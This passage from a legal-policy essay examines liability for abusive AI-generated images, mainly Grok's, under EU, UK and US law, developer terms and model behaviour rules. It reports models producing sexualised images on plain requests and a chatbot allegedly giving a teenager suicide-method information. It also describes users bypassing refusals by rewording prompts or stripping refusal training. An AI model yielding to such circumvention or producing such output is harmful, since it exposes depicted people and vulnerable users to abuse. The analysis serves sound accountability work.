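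Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, describes national market surveillance authorities as the main enforcers. Grok will probably be an exception, because the amendments give the Commission's AI Office exclusive competence over most systems whose provider and underlying model's developer belong to the same corporate group. They also make the Commission responsible for supervising AI embedded in very large platforms such as X.

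On the first day of the ban, the Commission also questioned companies whose services help people find the apps. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

### What "reasonable and adequate" requires

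Article 5 does not define "reasonable", so critics can fairly object to a fine of 7% of turnover under that standard. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council give some guidance by listing possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, limits on use, detection of abuse and a way for people to report it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood in each specific case. The assessment has to account for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification.

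The text defines "reasonable" less fully. Measures must be reasonable "for the specific AI system", which adds little to the word itself. The text also gives no threshold for "sufficiently", so a developer with the hypothetical filter above can't tell whether stopping 90% of abusive requests is enough, or whether the answer changes when a rival reaches 97%.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began to apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply before the guidelines are final. Even the final version may not settle much, since the Commission describes its existing guidelines on the other prohibited practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

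A precise rule would also have drawbacks. A statutory list of approved filters would be out of date within months, and a developer could install everything on the list while knowing that users had found a way past it. Negligence law has relied on a standard of "reasonable" care for well over a century. A developer whose tool grants most plain requests for sexualised pictures of real people, when its rivals decline them, can tell without a guideline that its safeguards are inadequate. A small company with decent but imperfect filters has much stronger grounds to object that the standard is vague.

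### British rules on nudification tools

Britain has focused on what a tool is designed to do. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison. In January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that the government would use the same bill to criminalise supplying tools designed to create intimate images without consent.

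A test based on design covers nudification apps but not general-purpose models, even those with very poor safeguards. It is easier to apply than the EU's second situation because the court doesn't have to decide how good a filter should have been. It also suits a criminal offence better, since it would be harsh to imprison people based on whether their safeguards were "adequate". But under that test, Grok's January images would not have been grounds to prosecute xAI for supplying Grok, because Grok has many other uses.

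A third approach would punish companies for failing to prevent misuse. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends "failure to prevent" liability "on the British model" for app stores, payment providers and others who keep nudification sites in business. Britain already has such an offence for bribery. A company commits it when someone acting for the company pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. If the same rule applied to AI developers, a developer whose user made an abusive image would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate.

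Duties on large developers address only part of the problem, as the same policy brief shows. Shultz and colleagues searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found eight members, all women, in manipulated sexual images that were still online, and another 22 on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool next to the member's name, biography or portrait. They conclude that most of the harm is on small sites, many of them offshore.

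### The Virginia and Oregon suits

American states have no equivalent of the EU ban to enforce against xAI, so Virginia and Oregon turned to consumer protection law. On 23 November 2026, they sued X Corp., SpaceX and the two companies that formerly used the xAI name. Both suits concern what the companies told the public. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) also reports the states' wider argument that the companies disregarded safety while building and releasing Grok.

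*Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia alleges the companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and deliberately concealed risks. Oregon also alleges misleading assurances and a failure to disclose known defects, but it further argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an "unconscionable" trade practice.

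Oregon's additional claim matters because a duty not to mislead holds a company only to its own promises. A developer that advertised its tool as unfiltered and dangerous would have misled nobody, but it could still be liable under the additional claim, which concerns the product rather than its description. That claim is also riskier, because a judge has to decide what safeguards Grok needed before calling their absence unconscionable, whereas comparing an advertisement with the facts is fairly easy.

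Penalties could reach $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. The totals depend on what the courts count as one violation, and Oregon asks that each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic count separately. Both states also seek court orders and the return of profits. An order could easily matter more than the money if it specified how Grok must behave.

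The company replied the same day. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes its statement, which said that people who tried to generate this material had violated its terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company added that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections earlier in the year and kept adjusting them as abusers changed tactics. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, accuses SpaceX of having "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards". No court has ruled on either account.

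The reply applies to CSAM that users obtained by trickery, but not to the January pictures that came from plain requests. The companies had also been warned. In January the Washington State Attorney General and others demanded assurances that the new safeguards were effective, durable and consistently enforced. Virginia says its investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the state sued. Inconsistent results might mean the safeguards work most of the time, so their value as evidence depends on how often the safeguards failed in those tests.

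### The duty to assess risks beforehand

The Digital Services Act, the basis of the Commission's investigation of Grok, imposes duties that apply before any misuse occurs. Very large platforms must assess the serious risks of their services at least once a year, and again before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then take reasonable measures against the risks they find. A company that skips the assessment breaches its duty whether or not users circumvented its safeguards.

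X may have a serious problem with its risk reporting. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, summarises a forthcoming study of X's three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to include it, though X could argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle's conclusion seems hard to dispute for the Grok account that replied to posts inside X, but the standalone app is a closer case.

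One of the reports did consider CSAM, which it called a "highly adversarial area", but it rated the spread of such material as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls sufficient. That rating might have been defensible for a service that only carried files its users already had, but it made much less sense once X had added a tool that could generate new material.

Vergnolle's finding does not quite prove a breach, because X could have made a separate assessment before introducing a Grok feature and left it out of the annual reports. Nor does it prove that an assessment would have prevented the January images. X might have written one, rated the risk low again and carried on. Companies carry out these assessments themselves, and a company in a hurry has every reason to find that its controls are fine. (Vergnolle also describes the estimated 23,000 images of children as CSAM, although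 the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted sexualised images, a broader category.)

Staffing may be better evidence than a written assessment of how seriously a company took the risk. Vergnolle cites reporting, based on internal documents, that the Grok team responsible for preventing major harms supposedly had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million in the last quarter of that year. If both figures are right, no written assessment could have had much effect, because hardly anyone was available to act on it.

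Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced the law it already had. The objection has some merit, since the Commission was already investigating Grok's introduction into X when the EU adopted the ban. But the older law applies its strictest duties only to very large platforms, so those duties don't cover a nudification app with 50,000 customers. The two laws also work together for Grok, because the amendments make the platform's risk assessment the starting point for supervising any AI system embedded in it.

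Ofcom's investigation of X is based on a similar British duty. The Online Safety Act requires a service to carry out a suitable risk assessment before significantly changing its design or operation, and the one-click edit button looks like such a change. The duty did not cover most of what happened in Grok's standalone app. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would close this gap by making all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content.

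### When circumvention excuses the developer

A developer that has taken proper precautions has a good excuse when somebody defeats them, and a poisoning case shows why. In 1986 Diane Elsroth died in New York State after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide and put back in their packaging. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal judge ruled for the manufacturer. The packaging had three tamper-resistant features, and the judge accepted that no package could keep out every determined criminal.

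The poisoner had to get past real barriers, but the user who typed "put her in a bikini" in January did not. A developer can therefore use this excuse only if there was a safeguard to circumvent, and the better the safeguard was, the stronger the excuse.

One way to judge a developer's safeguards is to compare them with those of rival products. If competing tools block the same disguised request, a better safeguard was evidently possible, and the developer could have fixed the weakness that users exploited. The comparison must also include harmless requests, because a rival may block attacks only by refusing much of what its customers ask for. If the same trick works on every tool, the developer has a better excuse. Koever notes that people can also get round the blocks that OpenAI and Google use.

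A developer can match industry practice and still fall short of what it owes. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Learned Hand still held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and available precaution. The EU's reference to the state of the art should perhaps also be read to mean the best methods available, not the average of what companies install.

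The excuse also weakens once the developer knows about the bypass. Suppose a security firm reports it on 1 March. A developer that had good safeguards bears little responsibility for the pictures users made with the bypass in February. If it still works in September, the developer has had six months to fix it, and the users' deviousness is a much weaker excuse. The EU ban likewise requires providers to correct misuse that people have observed or reported. Johnson & Johnson also strengthened its safeguards as it learned more. It had introduced the tamper-resistant packaging after seven people in the Chicago area died from poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, and after Elsroth's death it stopped selling its non-prescription medicines in capsules.

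A company that runs its own tool can often detect when a user has bypassed its safeguards without outside help. If a user gets an abusive image on the fortieth attempt, the company's servers hold a record of the thirty-nine refusals before it. Letting the same account keep trying indefinitely is a choice about safeguards, just as a bank chooses how many wrong PIN entries to allow.

None of this is possible once people have downloaded a model to their own computers. A user with modest skills may be able to remove the refusal training. I think this loss of control means the developer owes more before release, rather than less overall. It could, for example, remove sexual material from the training data. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, but the filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, and the company loosened it for version 2.1 a few weeks later.

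The EU amendments take a middle course. Corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the developer released the system, and the preamble gives open-source releases as an example. According to Koever, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, creates a new system and is responsible for it. AlgorithmWatch had warned that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies.

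The original developer is responsible for foreseeable abuse that requires no "significant technical modification", but what counts as significant may change over time. Removing a model's safeguards may take an expert a week this year and a beginner an afternoon next year. If the test is how hard the modification is, a developer could become responsible for more abuse as other people publish better instructions. German criminal law may have a similar effect, since moderation can be judged by the standards current when the user downloads the model.

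### Strict filters and free expression

Filters also stop people from saying and making things they have a right to. A strict nudity filter may refuse a breast-cancer leaflet, a life-drawing exercise or a cartoon of a naked prime minister. A company can be fined 7% of its turnover for letting abusive images through, but it normally pays nothing for refusing lawful requests. In the example above, a company worried about fines might well choose the very strict setting and refuse 98,000 legitimate requests a day.

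This is a serious objection to a general duty to prevent offensive output, but the EU ban is much narrower. It does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, nudes of unidentifiable people, or partial nudity. It also permits medical uses and pictures that the person depicted has explicitly agreed to. The European Parliament and Council argue that the interference with free expression is proportionate partly for these reasons, and partly because a general-purpose tool needs only reasonable and adequate safeguards. Musk drew a rather similar line in a post of 14 January, reproduced by Popular AI, where he wrote that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but "not real ones".

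A rule against making nude images of people without their consent may still require a filter that blocks consensual ones. Software can't detect whether the person in a photograph has consented, and a woman editing her own picture looks much like a stranger editing it. The developer can ask for proof of consent, which means collecting identity documents alongside nude photographs, or it can refuse everyone. For a general-purpose tool, refusing everyone seems less harmful, because the woman can still edit her picture in ordinary software, while someone whose image a stranger has altered can't undo it.

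American developers may also have a constitutional argument if courts treat a model's output as protected speech. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to do so at that early stage of the case, but other judges may disagree. The argument would be strongest against a law requiring text filters. A threat and a line from a crime novel can use the same words, so a filter strict enough to stop the threats would also block the work of many novelists.

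## How developers assign responsibility in their own rules

Most developers assign responsibility both to users and to themselves. Their contracts usually make users responsible for whatever they get out of the model. In their rules for how the model should behave, the same companies decide which requests it should refuse and treat harmful replies as something they have to prevent.

### What users agree to

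*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) compared the 21 documents that made up the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat on 6 November 2025. Two people separately answered 59 questions about each service, such as who is liable for outputs. In 57 cases one of them had missed or misread something, and in 29 they gave different answers, so a colleague with experience of legal terms went through each discrepancy with them. The study did not include xAI.

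All six companies made users solely responsible for keeping inputs and outputs within the rules, and liable if a third party complained about either. None accepted liability for outputs. Every company could suspend or close an account over a violation, but none explained how a user was supposed to control what the model produced.

Pandit and colleagues call these responsibilities unworkable because the output depends on the company's model and on standing instructions that the user can't see. A user who gets a bad result can only reword the prompt and "hope for the best". They also summarise an earlier study of 13 providers, which reached a similar conclusion and found that the companies presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, much like hosts.

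The objection is strong where the model adds harm that nobody requested. It is weak for a man who asks for a nude picture of a colleague, since he needs no guidance to know what he is asking for. The trouble is that the terms treat both users alike. (The study recorded what the terms say. Whether a court would enforce them is another matter.)

X's terms of 15 January 2026 likewise count prompts and outputs as the user's content, make the user responsible for it, and forbid attempts to get round the safeguards. X announced the terms in December, before the surge of sexualised images, so they weren't a response to it, although they took effect the day after Musk blamed "adversarial hacking".

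Some companies also give users ownership of what the model makes. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) reviewed 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, including the general terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under OpenAI's January 2026 terms, users "own the Output" and must check that it is accurate and suitable. Anthropic's terms also assign outputs to the user, state that use of the service is "solely at your own risk", and cap the company's total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Google lets users keep any intellectual property rights they hold in their content.

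A company that gives away its copyright in a picture can still have duties to other people over that picture, just as a car dealer may still be responsible for the brakes on a car it has sold.

### How an indemnity works

xAI's terms, as quoted by Techdirt, include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. Users agree to cover "any and all claims" related to their use of the service or to "your User Content or Outputs", including xAI's legal fees. The clause is broad but not unusual. OpenAI and Google ask for a similar promise in their general terms, but only from businesses and organisations. Among the coding tools that Treude reviewed, JetBrains, Replit and Cursor also have indemnities.

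Suppose a woman sues xAI over a picture a user requested and wins $300,000, and xAI spends another $200,000 on lawyers. If the indemnity is enforceable, xAI can demand the full $500,000 from the user. The woman is still entitled to collect her $300,000 from xAI. If the user has only $20,000, xAI bears the other $480,000. The clause therefore only assigns the cost between xAI and its user, and in practice it often won't shift the full amount to the user.

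If Texas law governs xAI's terms, it may weaken the clause further. In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that a company that wants someone else to pay for its own negligence must say so specifically. Broad wording such as "any and all claims" is not enough by itself, and the court later extended the rule to the cost of defending such claims. Most of the people suing xAI accuse it of carelessness in designing Grok. Unless the terms expressly cover such carelessness, users might not have to pay for those claims.

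Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms they studied may be unfair in this sense. The new Product Liability Directive also prevents a company from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person under that directive.

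### People who never agreed to the terms

xAI's terms make the user "solely" responsible, but a contract binds only the people who agree to it. A woman whose photograph someone else uploads hasn't agreed to the terms, and the user can't waive her rights. The terms therefore can't take away her claim against xAI.

The position is more complicated when the person depicted also has an account, because the developer can try to enforce its terms against them. xAI has done this to Ashley St. Clair, who sued over Grok images of herself. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), xAI alleges in a Texas case that she breached its terms by suing in New York. In April she asked the judge to dismiss the Texas case, calling it "jurisdictional bullying".

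The clause at issue there determines where somebody may sue, not who was at fault, but it can still matter a good deal. X's terms send cases to a federal district in northern Texas that does not include the company's headquarters, which law professor Eric Goldman described to KQED as "a form of judge shopping". Goldman also said that courts are inconsistent about whether users are bound when a company updates its terms, and that much depends on the design of the screen. One of the four plaintiffs in the San José class action does not appear to use X, so X's terms are a particularly poor argument against her.

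### Where developers accept the risk

Developers can accept responsibility for outputs by contract, and several do so for copyright. Starting in 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend paying business customers, and cover certain costs, if someone sued over copyright in a model's output. Under these terms the company indemnifies the customer, instead of the customer indemnifying the company.

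These promises have conditions. OpenAI's does not apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filters or safety features, as Treude notes. Google's excludes customers who set out to infringe somebody's rights. These conditions sensibly leave the company with the risk of what the model does in ordinary use, and the customer with the risk of deliberate abuse and of switching off the safeguards.

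The business terms undermine the idea that a developer can't answer for outputs because it doesn't choose the prompts. It doesn't choose its business customers' prompts either, yet it covers those customers against copyright claims. A defender could fairly reply that copyright claims are easier to insure against and that a company can charge large customers for the cover. But these points concern price, and they don't show that an individual user can control the model any better than a corporation can.

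### *xAI v. Harwood*

On 14 July 2026 xAI brought a contract claim against one of its users, Terry Harwood of South Carolina, in a federal court in Texas. According to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026), the complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's January post warning about uploading, and calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

The Next Web reported that the case was understood to be the first an AI company had brought against a user over its own system's output. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, more cautiously calls it one of the first. Tech Brew points to a related case from 2024, in which Microsoft sued a group that had allegedly stolen access credentials and broken into an image generator to make harmful pictures, including intimate images of celebrities. Harwood, by contrast, had accounts and typed requests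 into them, and there is no evidence that he broke into anything.

xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026, and asked Grok to sexualise them. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reports the claim that Grok refused on "numerous occasions" and that he kept submitting edited prompts until he had got round the safeguards. Harwood also faces eight criminal charges in South Carolina for the sexual exploitation of minors. Those charges and xAI's account are allegations.

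If xAI is right, Harwood circumvented Grok's safeguards, whereas most of the January images came from plain requests. Repeated refusals would help xAI prove that he knew he was breaking the rules. But they would also help a victim who sued xAI, because the company's servers recorded them for ten weeks while both accounts apparently stayed open. Much also depends on how he edited his prompts. The safeguard was weak if he got past it by changing a few words, but less so if he had to hide his purpose behind an elaborate false story.

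xAI wants damages and an order barring Harwood from Grok. It also wants him to pay its "reasonable expenses" in defending any suit by his victims, as quoted in PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026). The complaint calls the indemnity "clear and conspicuous", probably because Texas courts also require such a clause to be conspicuous.

To show that it enforces its rules, xAI cites more than 52,000 account suspensions and 244 arrests that followed its reports. These figures cover actions taken after users broke the rules. They don't include how many abusive requests Grok refused or granted, which is needed to judge its safeguards.

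Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, criticised the lawsuit. He thought it "quite a move" to sue somebody for using a tool in a way the company had enabled, and recalled that Musk had laughed about such pictures and promoted them. Deepfake Watch found the timing suspicious because xAI had just had a bad week in court. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM* says that until that week Musk had declined to enforce the consequences he had threatened. That is wrong if even a fraction of the suspensions and arrests is real.

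Masnick's criticism is the strongest, but it doesn't defeat the claim against Harwood, because a user can break a contract even with a company that has behaved badly. Musk's jokes were about bikini pictures of adults and of himself, and nobody could have taken them as permission to sexualise children. The criticism is stronger against the indemnity, which xAI is using to ask somebody else to pay for lawsuits about its own conduct.

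### The suit against an Arkansas photographer

In August xAI brought a second suit, against an Arkansas photographer whom police had arrested in June. Schonauer (2026) reports in *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* that the photographer allegedly used Grok to turn photographs of his young clients into explicit images, and that xAI argues he is responsible for the results.

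Families in Arkansas are suing xAI at the same time, according to the OECD. Potts Law Firm (2026) announced on 14 August that it had filed a suit in federal court there on behalf of a 16-year-old boy, its fourth against xAI over such images.

The families trusted a photographer with pictures of their children and had no reason to read xAI's terms. If a court holds xAI liable to them, xAI can try to recover the money from the photographer, but his promise to xAI is no defence against the families' claims. No public ruling appears to have decided whether either man must indemnify the company.

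### OpenAI's plea of misuse

OpenAI has used its terms against the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old user who died by suicide. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued the company in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods.

In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It pleaded that any harm was caused, at least in part, by his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It noted that its terms bar people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid using it for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

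Defendants often list every defence they might need in their answer to a complaint, so the wording shows which defences OpenAI wanted to preserve and doesn't prove anything about Adam. The wording also conflates two meanings of "misuse". In a contract, misuse is whatever the terms forbid. In California product liability law, a manufacturer that relies on misuse has to show that it was too extraordinary for anyone to have reasonably foreseen and should count as the sole cause of the harm. A company will have trouble arguing that a use was unforeseeable if it had already written a rule against it.

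The plea also differs from xAI's claim against Harwood because Adam was the person harmed. California generally lets minors withdraw from contracts, and his parents' claim for their own loss does not rest on any agreement they made with OpenAI, so the contract may not be more relevant here, even though Adam had an account and Harwood's alleged victims may not have. The cases differ morally as well, because Harwood allegedly tried to exploit other people, whereas a teenager in distress is one of the people the safeguards were supposed to protect.

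### Anthropic's constitution

Developers who write rules for a model's behaviour, by contrast, take the user's wishes as given and have to decide what the model should do about them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long document setting out how its Claude models should behave, which it calls a constitution and uses in training them.

The constitution holds uninstructed behaviour, which the model adds on its own judgement, to a higher standard than instructed behaviour, which somebody asked for. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions.

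It separately distinguishes harm the model does directly from harm that comes about through "the free actions of a third party", and treats direct harm as worse. The example is a locksmith who breaks into a house, compared with one who taught a lockpicking class to somebody who later broke in. The two distinctions give four combinations, which can be illustrated with an image tool and a chatbot:

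| | Somebody asked for it | Nobody asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | The tool undresses a woman in a photograph on request and posts the result | The tool adds nudity to a request for a clothed picture and posts the result |
| Harm through another person's choice | A chatbot explains how locks work to someone who later burgles a house | A chatbot suggests an easy way into a neighbour's house, and the user tries it |

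By these standards, the top right is the worst of the four and the bottom left is the most excusable. Most of the images that Grok posted in January belong in the top right. The user's choice to request the image still matters, but less than it does with the lockpicking class, because Grok itself made the picture and published it. An image from Grok's private app is harder to classify. The harm is direct if the wrong lies in making the picture, but it depends on what the user does next if the wrong lies in showing the picture to other people.

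The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in that context and choose the response that would be best overall, since it usually can't check who somebody is or why they are asking. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to grant even if most senders mean badly, because the answer could do little harm.

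Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who send a request would use the answer to hurt somebody, and the other 999 would each get some benefit from it. Answering everyone is worthwhile only if the harm from one misuse is less than 999 times the benefit to one honest sender. A warning about which cleaning products not to mix easily meets that condition, but detailed help with a nerve agent doesn't, whatever reason the sender gives.

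The terms of service treat each output as one user's doing. Under the constitution's approach, the developer has chosen a response for a whole group of users and can expect some misuse, so it can't treat each case as an isolated surprise. But if the response was the best one available for the whole group, the developer may have done nothing wrong even when one user abuses it, and that user is still fully to blame.

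This weighing does not apply to a short list of things the constitution says Claude should never do, whoever asks and whatever the argument. Generating CSAM is on that list.

In the constitution, Anthropic describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude. It also says that businesses building products on Claude take on responsibility for appropriate use when they accept its usage policies, and that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse. These statements are compatible with each other but harder to reconcile with the consumer terms, under which people use the service "solely" at their own risk. The best defence of Anthropic is that the terms allocate losses between the company and its customer, while the constitution is about how the model ought to behave. Even so, someone who read only the terms would get a very incomplete idea of what Anthropic thinks it owes other people.

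### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in May 2024 and has revised several times. The first version separated the user's responsibility from the developer's unusually clearly. In one example, a user asks for shoplifting tips and the model should refuse. In another, a user says they run a shop and asks which methods shoplifters use, and the model should answer. OpenAI acknowledged that the second user might be lying, but it classed that as human misuse rather than misbehaviour by the AI, so the remedy was to act against the user's account.

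This is close to the ordinary view that deceiving a careful assistant shifts much of the blame to the deceiver. It also implies that if the model in the first example gives shoplifting tips to a person who openly asks for them, OpenAI's rules count that as the model's failure, even though the user chose to ask.

In its 2025 revisions to the Model Spec, OpenAI listed three ways a model can cause harm: pursuing the wrong goals, making mistakes, and following harmful instructions. The Grok dispute concerns the third, which OpenAI counts among the risks its rules must control. The Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from the business using the model, then the user's. Defaults come last and apply where nobody has said otherwise. A user can therefore change the tone of a reply but can't remove the ban on sexual content involving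 minors.

One rule in those revisions relies directly on OpenAI's terms, which forbid users from violating other people's rights. When a user supplies material and asks the model to transform it, the model should generally assume on that basis that the user has permission. This assumption is reasonable for translating a letter, but on its own it would be dangerous for photographs of strangers. OpenAI limits it by excluding transformations that would add harm beyond what was already in the material. Editing a holiday picture to undress somebody adds harm, so the user's agreement to the terms would not be enough to permit it.

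The Raines cite the Model Spec against OpenAI in their amended complaint of October 2025, which alleges that the company once told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, then weakened the rule in 2024 by telling it not to end such conversations. OpenAI had a plausible reason for the change, since abruptly refusing to talk to someone in distress can harm them, and the new rule also called for encouraging them to find support. A court will have to decide whether the change was careless, but the dispute concerns a default that OpenAI wrote, and the terms of use could not settle it.

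### xAI's rules for users and for Grok

xAI has published rules of both kinds, and they point in different directions. The policies that Techdirt quotes from the July complaint forbid users from "undressing or nudifying real persons", depicting people's likenesses in a pornographic manner, and sexualising children. They are as strict as anyone could want.

Claimants in London and California quote standing instructions to Grok that allowed adult sexual content by default. Unless xAI had set limits elsewhere, the company prohibited its users from doing something that it had not clearly told Grok to refuse.

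Musk wrote in a post on 14 January that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal" (reproduced in Datta, 2026, *Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's xAI*). This is a fairly weak general rule for a model, because a picture can be abusive without being illegal where the user lives.

xAI has set a numerical target for some requests. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 called for Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, a category that covers matters such as chemical and biological weapons. That is a commitment about default behaviour of just the right kind, because it is a rate that outsiders could in principle test. It did not extend to intimate images. In the Reuters tests five months later, Grok produced sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 attempts.

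### Whether writing the rules means accepting responsibility

A developer does not accept liability for every harmful output by publishing behaviour rules. Anthropic's constitution mostly explains the company's aims, and Anthropic acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect. OpenAI's Model Spec also states how models should behave without guaranteeing that they will.

American courts sometimes hold online companies to what they have said. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her with nude pictures. A Yahoo employee promised to have them removed, but nothing happened for about two months. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked her claim that Yahoo had been negligent, but not a claim based on the employee's promise. The court added that a general policy of monitoring content would not have been enough to support such a claim.

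The same court went a little further in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024). Yolo ran an anonymous messaging app and had told users that it would unmask and ban people who harassed others. The plaintiffs said it never did. The court allowed their claims that Yolo had misled them to proceed, but rejected their claims that the app was defective.

A sentence such as "we ban anyone who makes these images" could therefore create liability more easily than many pages explaining how a model should weigh harms. The person depicted may still have trouble using it, because often she has never read the company's promises and so can't say she relied on them. State governments don't have this difficulty. The two attorneys general in Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) are suing partly over what the companies told the public about safety.

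A developer's behaviour rules are evidence that it controls how its model responds. A company that has written down how its model should answer different kinds of people can't easily claim that the answer depends only on the user. A claimant can also measure the product against the rules. If a developer's rules call for refusal but its model complies with nine out of ten plain requests, the developer has failed to meet its own standard.

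If courts rely too heavily on published rules as evidence, companies will be tempted to publish vague rules or none, and outsiders will know less about how the models are supposed to behave. Courts can reduce that temptation by asking the same question of a developer that has published nothing. Its model still grants some requests and refuses others, and someone at the company chose the settings or decided not to change them.

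## How fault is divided when both are to blame

A judge or jury may well decide that the user was wrong to ask for an abusive image and that the developer was careless to supply it. What each is then responsible for depends on how shared responsibility works. People arguing about Grok tend to assume one of two views on this without saying which.

On the fixed-sum view, the user and the developer divide a fixed amount of responsibility for an image, so the more the user bears, the less the developer does. On the separate-duties view, the user had a duty not to abuse anyone, and the developer had a duty to take reasonable care that its tool would not help with abuse. Each is fully responsible for breaching its own duty.

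The best argument for the fixed-sum view is that shares of compensation have to add up to 100%. A woman who has lost $100,000 should receive $100,000, however many people wronged her. If the user pays her $90,000, the developer should owe her at most $10,000.

The separate-duties view explains blame better than the view that blame is a fixed sum. Suppose a developer releases an image editor without a working filter. One user undresses a colleague in a photograph for amusement, and another does the same to drive a colleague out of her job. If blame is a fixed sum and the second user takes a bigger share, the developer is less to blame for the second picture than for the first, although it did the same thing both times.

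Germani and Spitale (2026) similarly argue in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* that developers, institutions, users and societies share responsibility for what language models produce, and that sharing it does not lessen it. In their view, each party's obligations depend on the kind of influence it has. Their main example is a user who asks for a one-sided medical argument and presents it as objective, but the same reasoning applies to images.

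Suppose that the developer was careful and a malicious user got past its safeguards. Both views blame only the user, but the fixed-sum view oddly implies that the developer's care makes him guiltier. If he bore 90% of the blame when the developer was careless, he now bears 100%. He may be somewhat worse for having worked harder to get past the safeguards, but that is his own doing. On the separate-duties view, he is fully to blame in both cases.

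A defender of the fixed sum could reasonably reply that percentages only compare the parties and that the total can vary. But a developer with 10% could then still be seriously at fault, though much less so than the user. The fixed-sum view therefore works for compensation but poorly for blame or punishment, since no regulator would reduce a company's fine because a user was sent to prison.

### Who pays when the user has no money

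In most American states, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Under several liability, a defendant pays only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any defendant at fault. A defendant that has paid more than its share can then claim the excess from the others, which lawyers call contribution.

Suppose that the damages are $100,000 and the jury puts 90% of the fault on the user, 10% on the developer and none on the victim. If the user can pay, both rules usually leave him $90,000 poorer and the developer $10,000 poorer, though under joint liability the developer may have to pay first and then pursue him. The rules diverge when he has nothing:

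| Rule | Developer pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000, plus a worthless claim against the user for $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| California's mixed rule, if $20,000 of the loss is economic | $28,000 | $28,000 |

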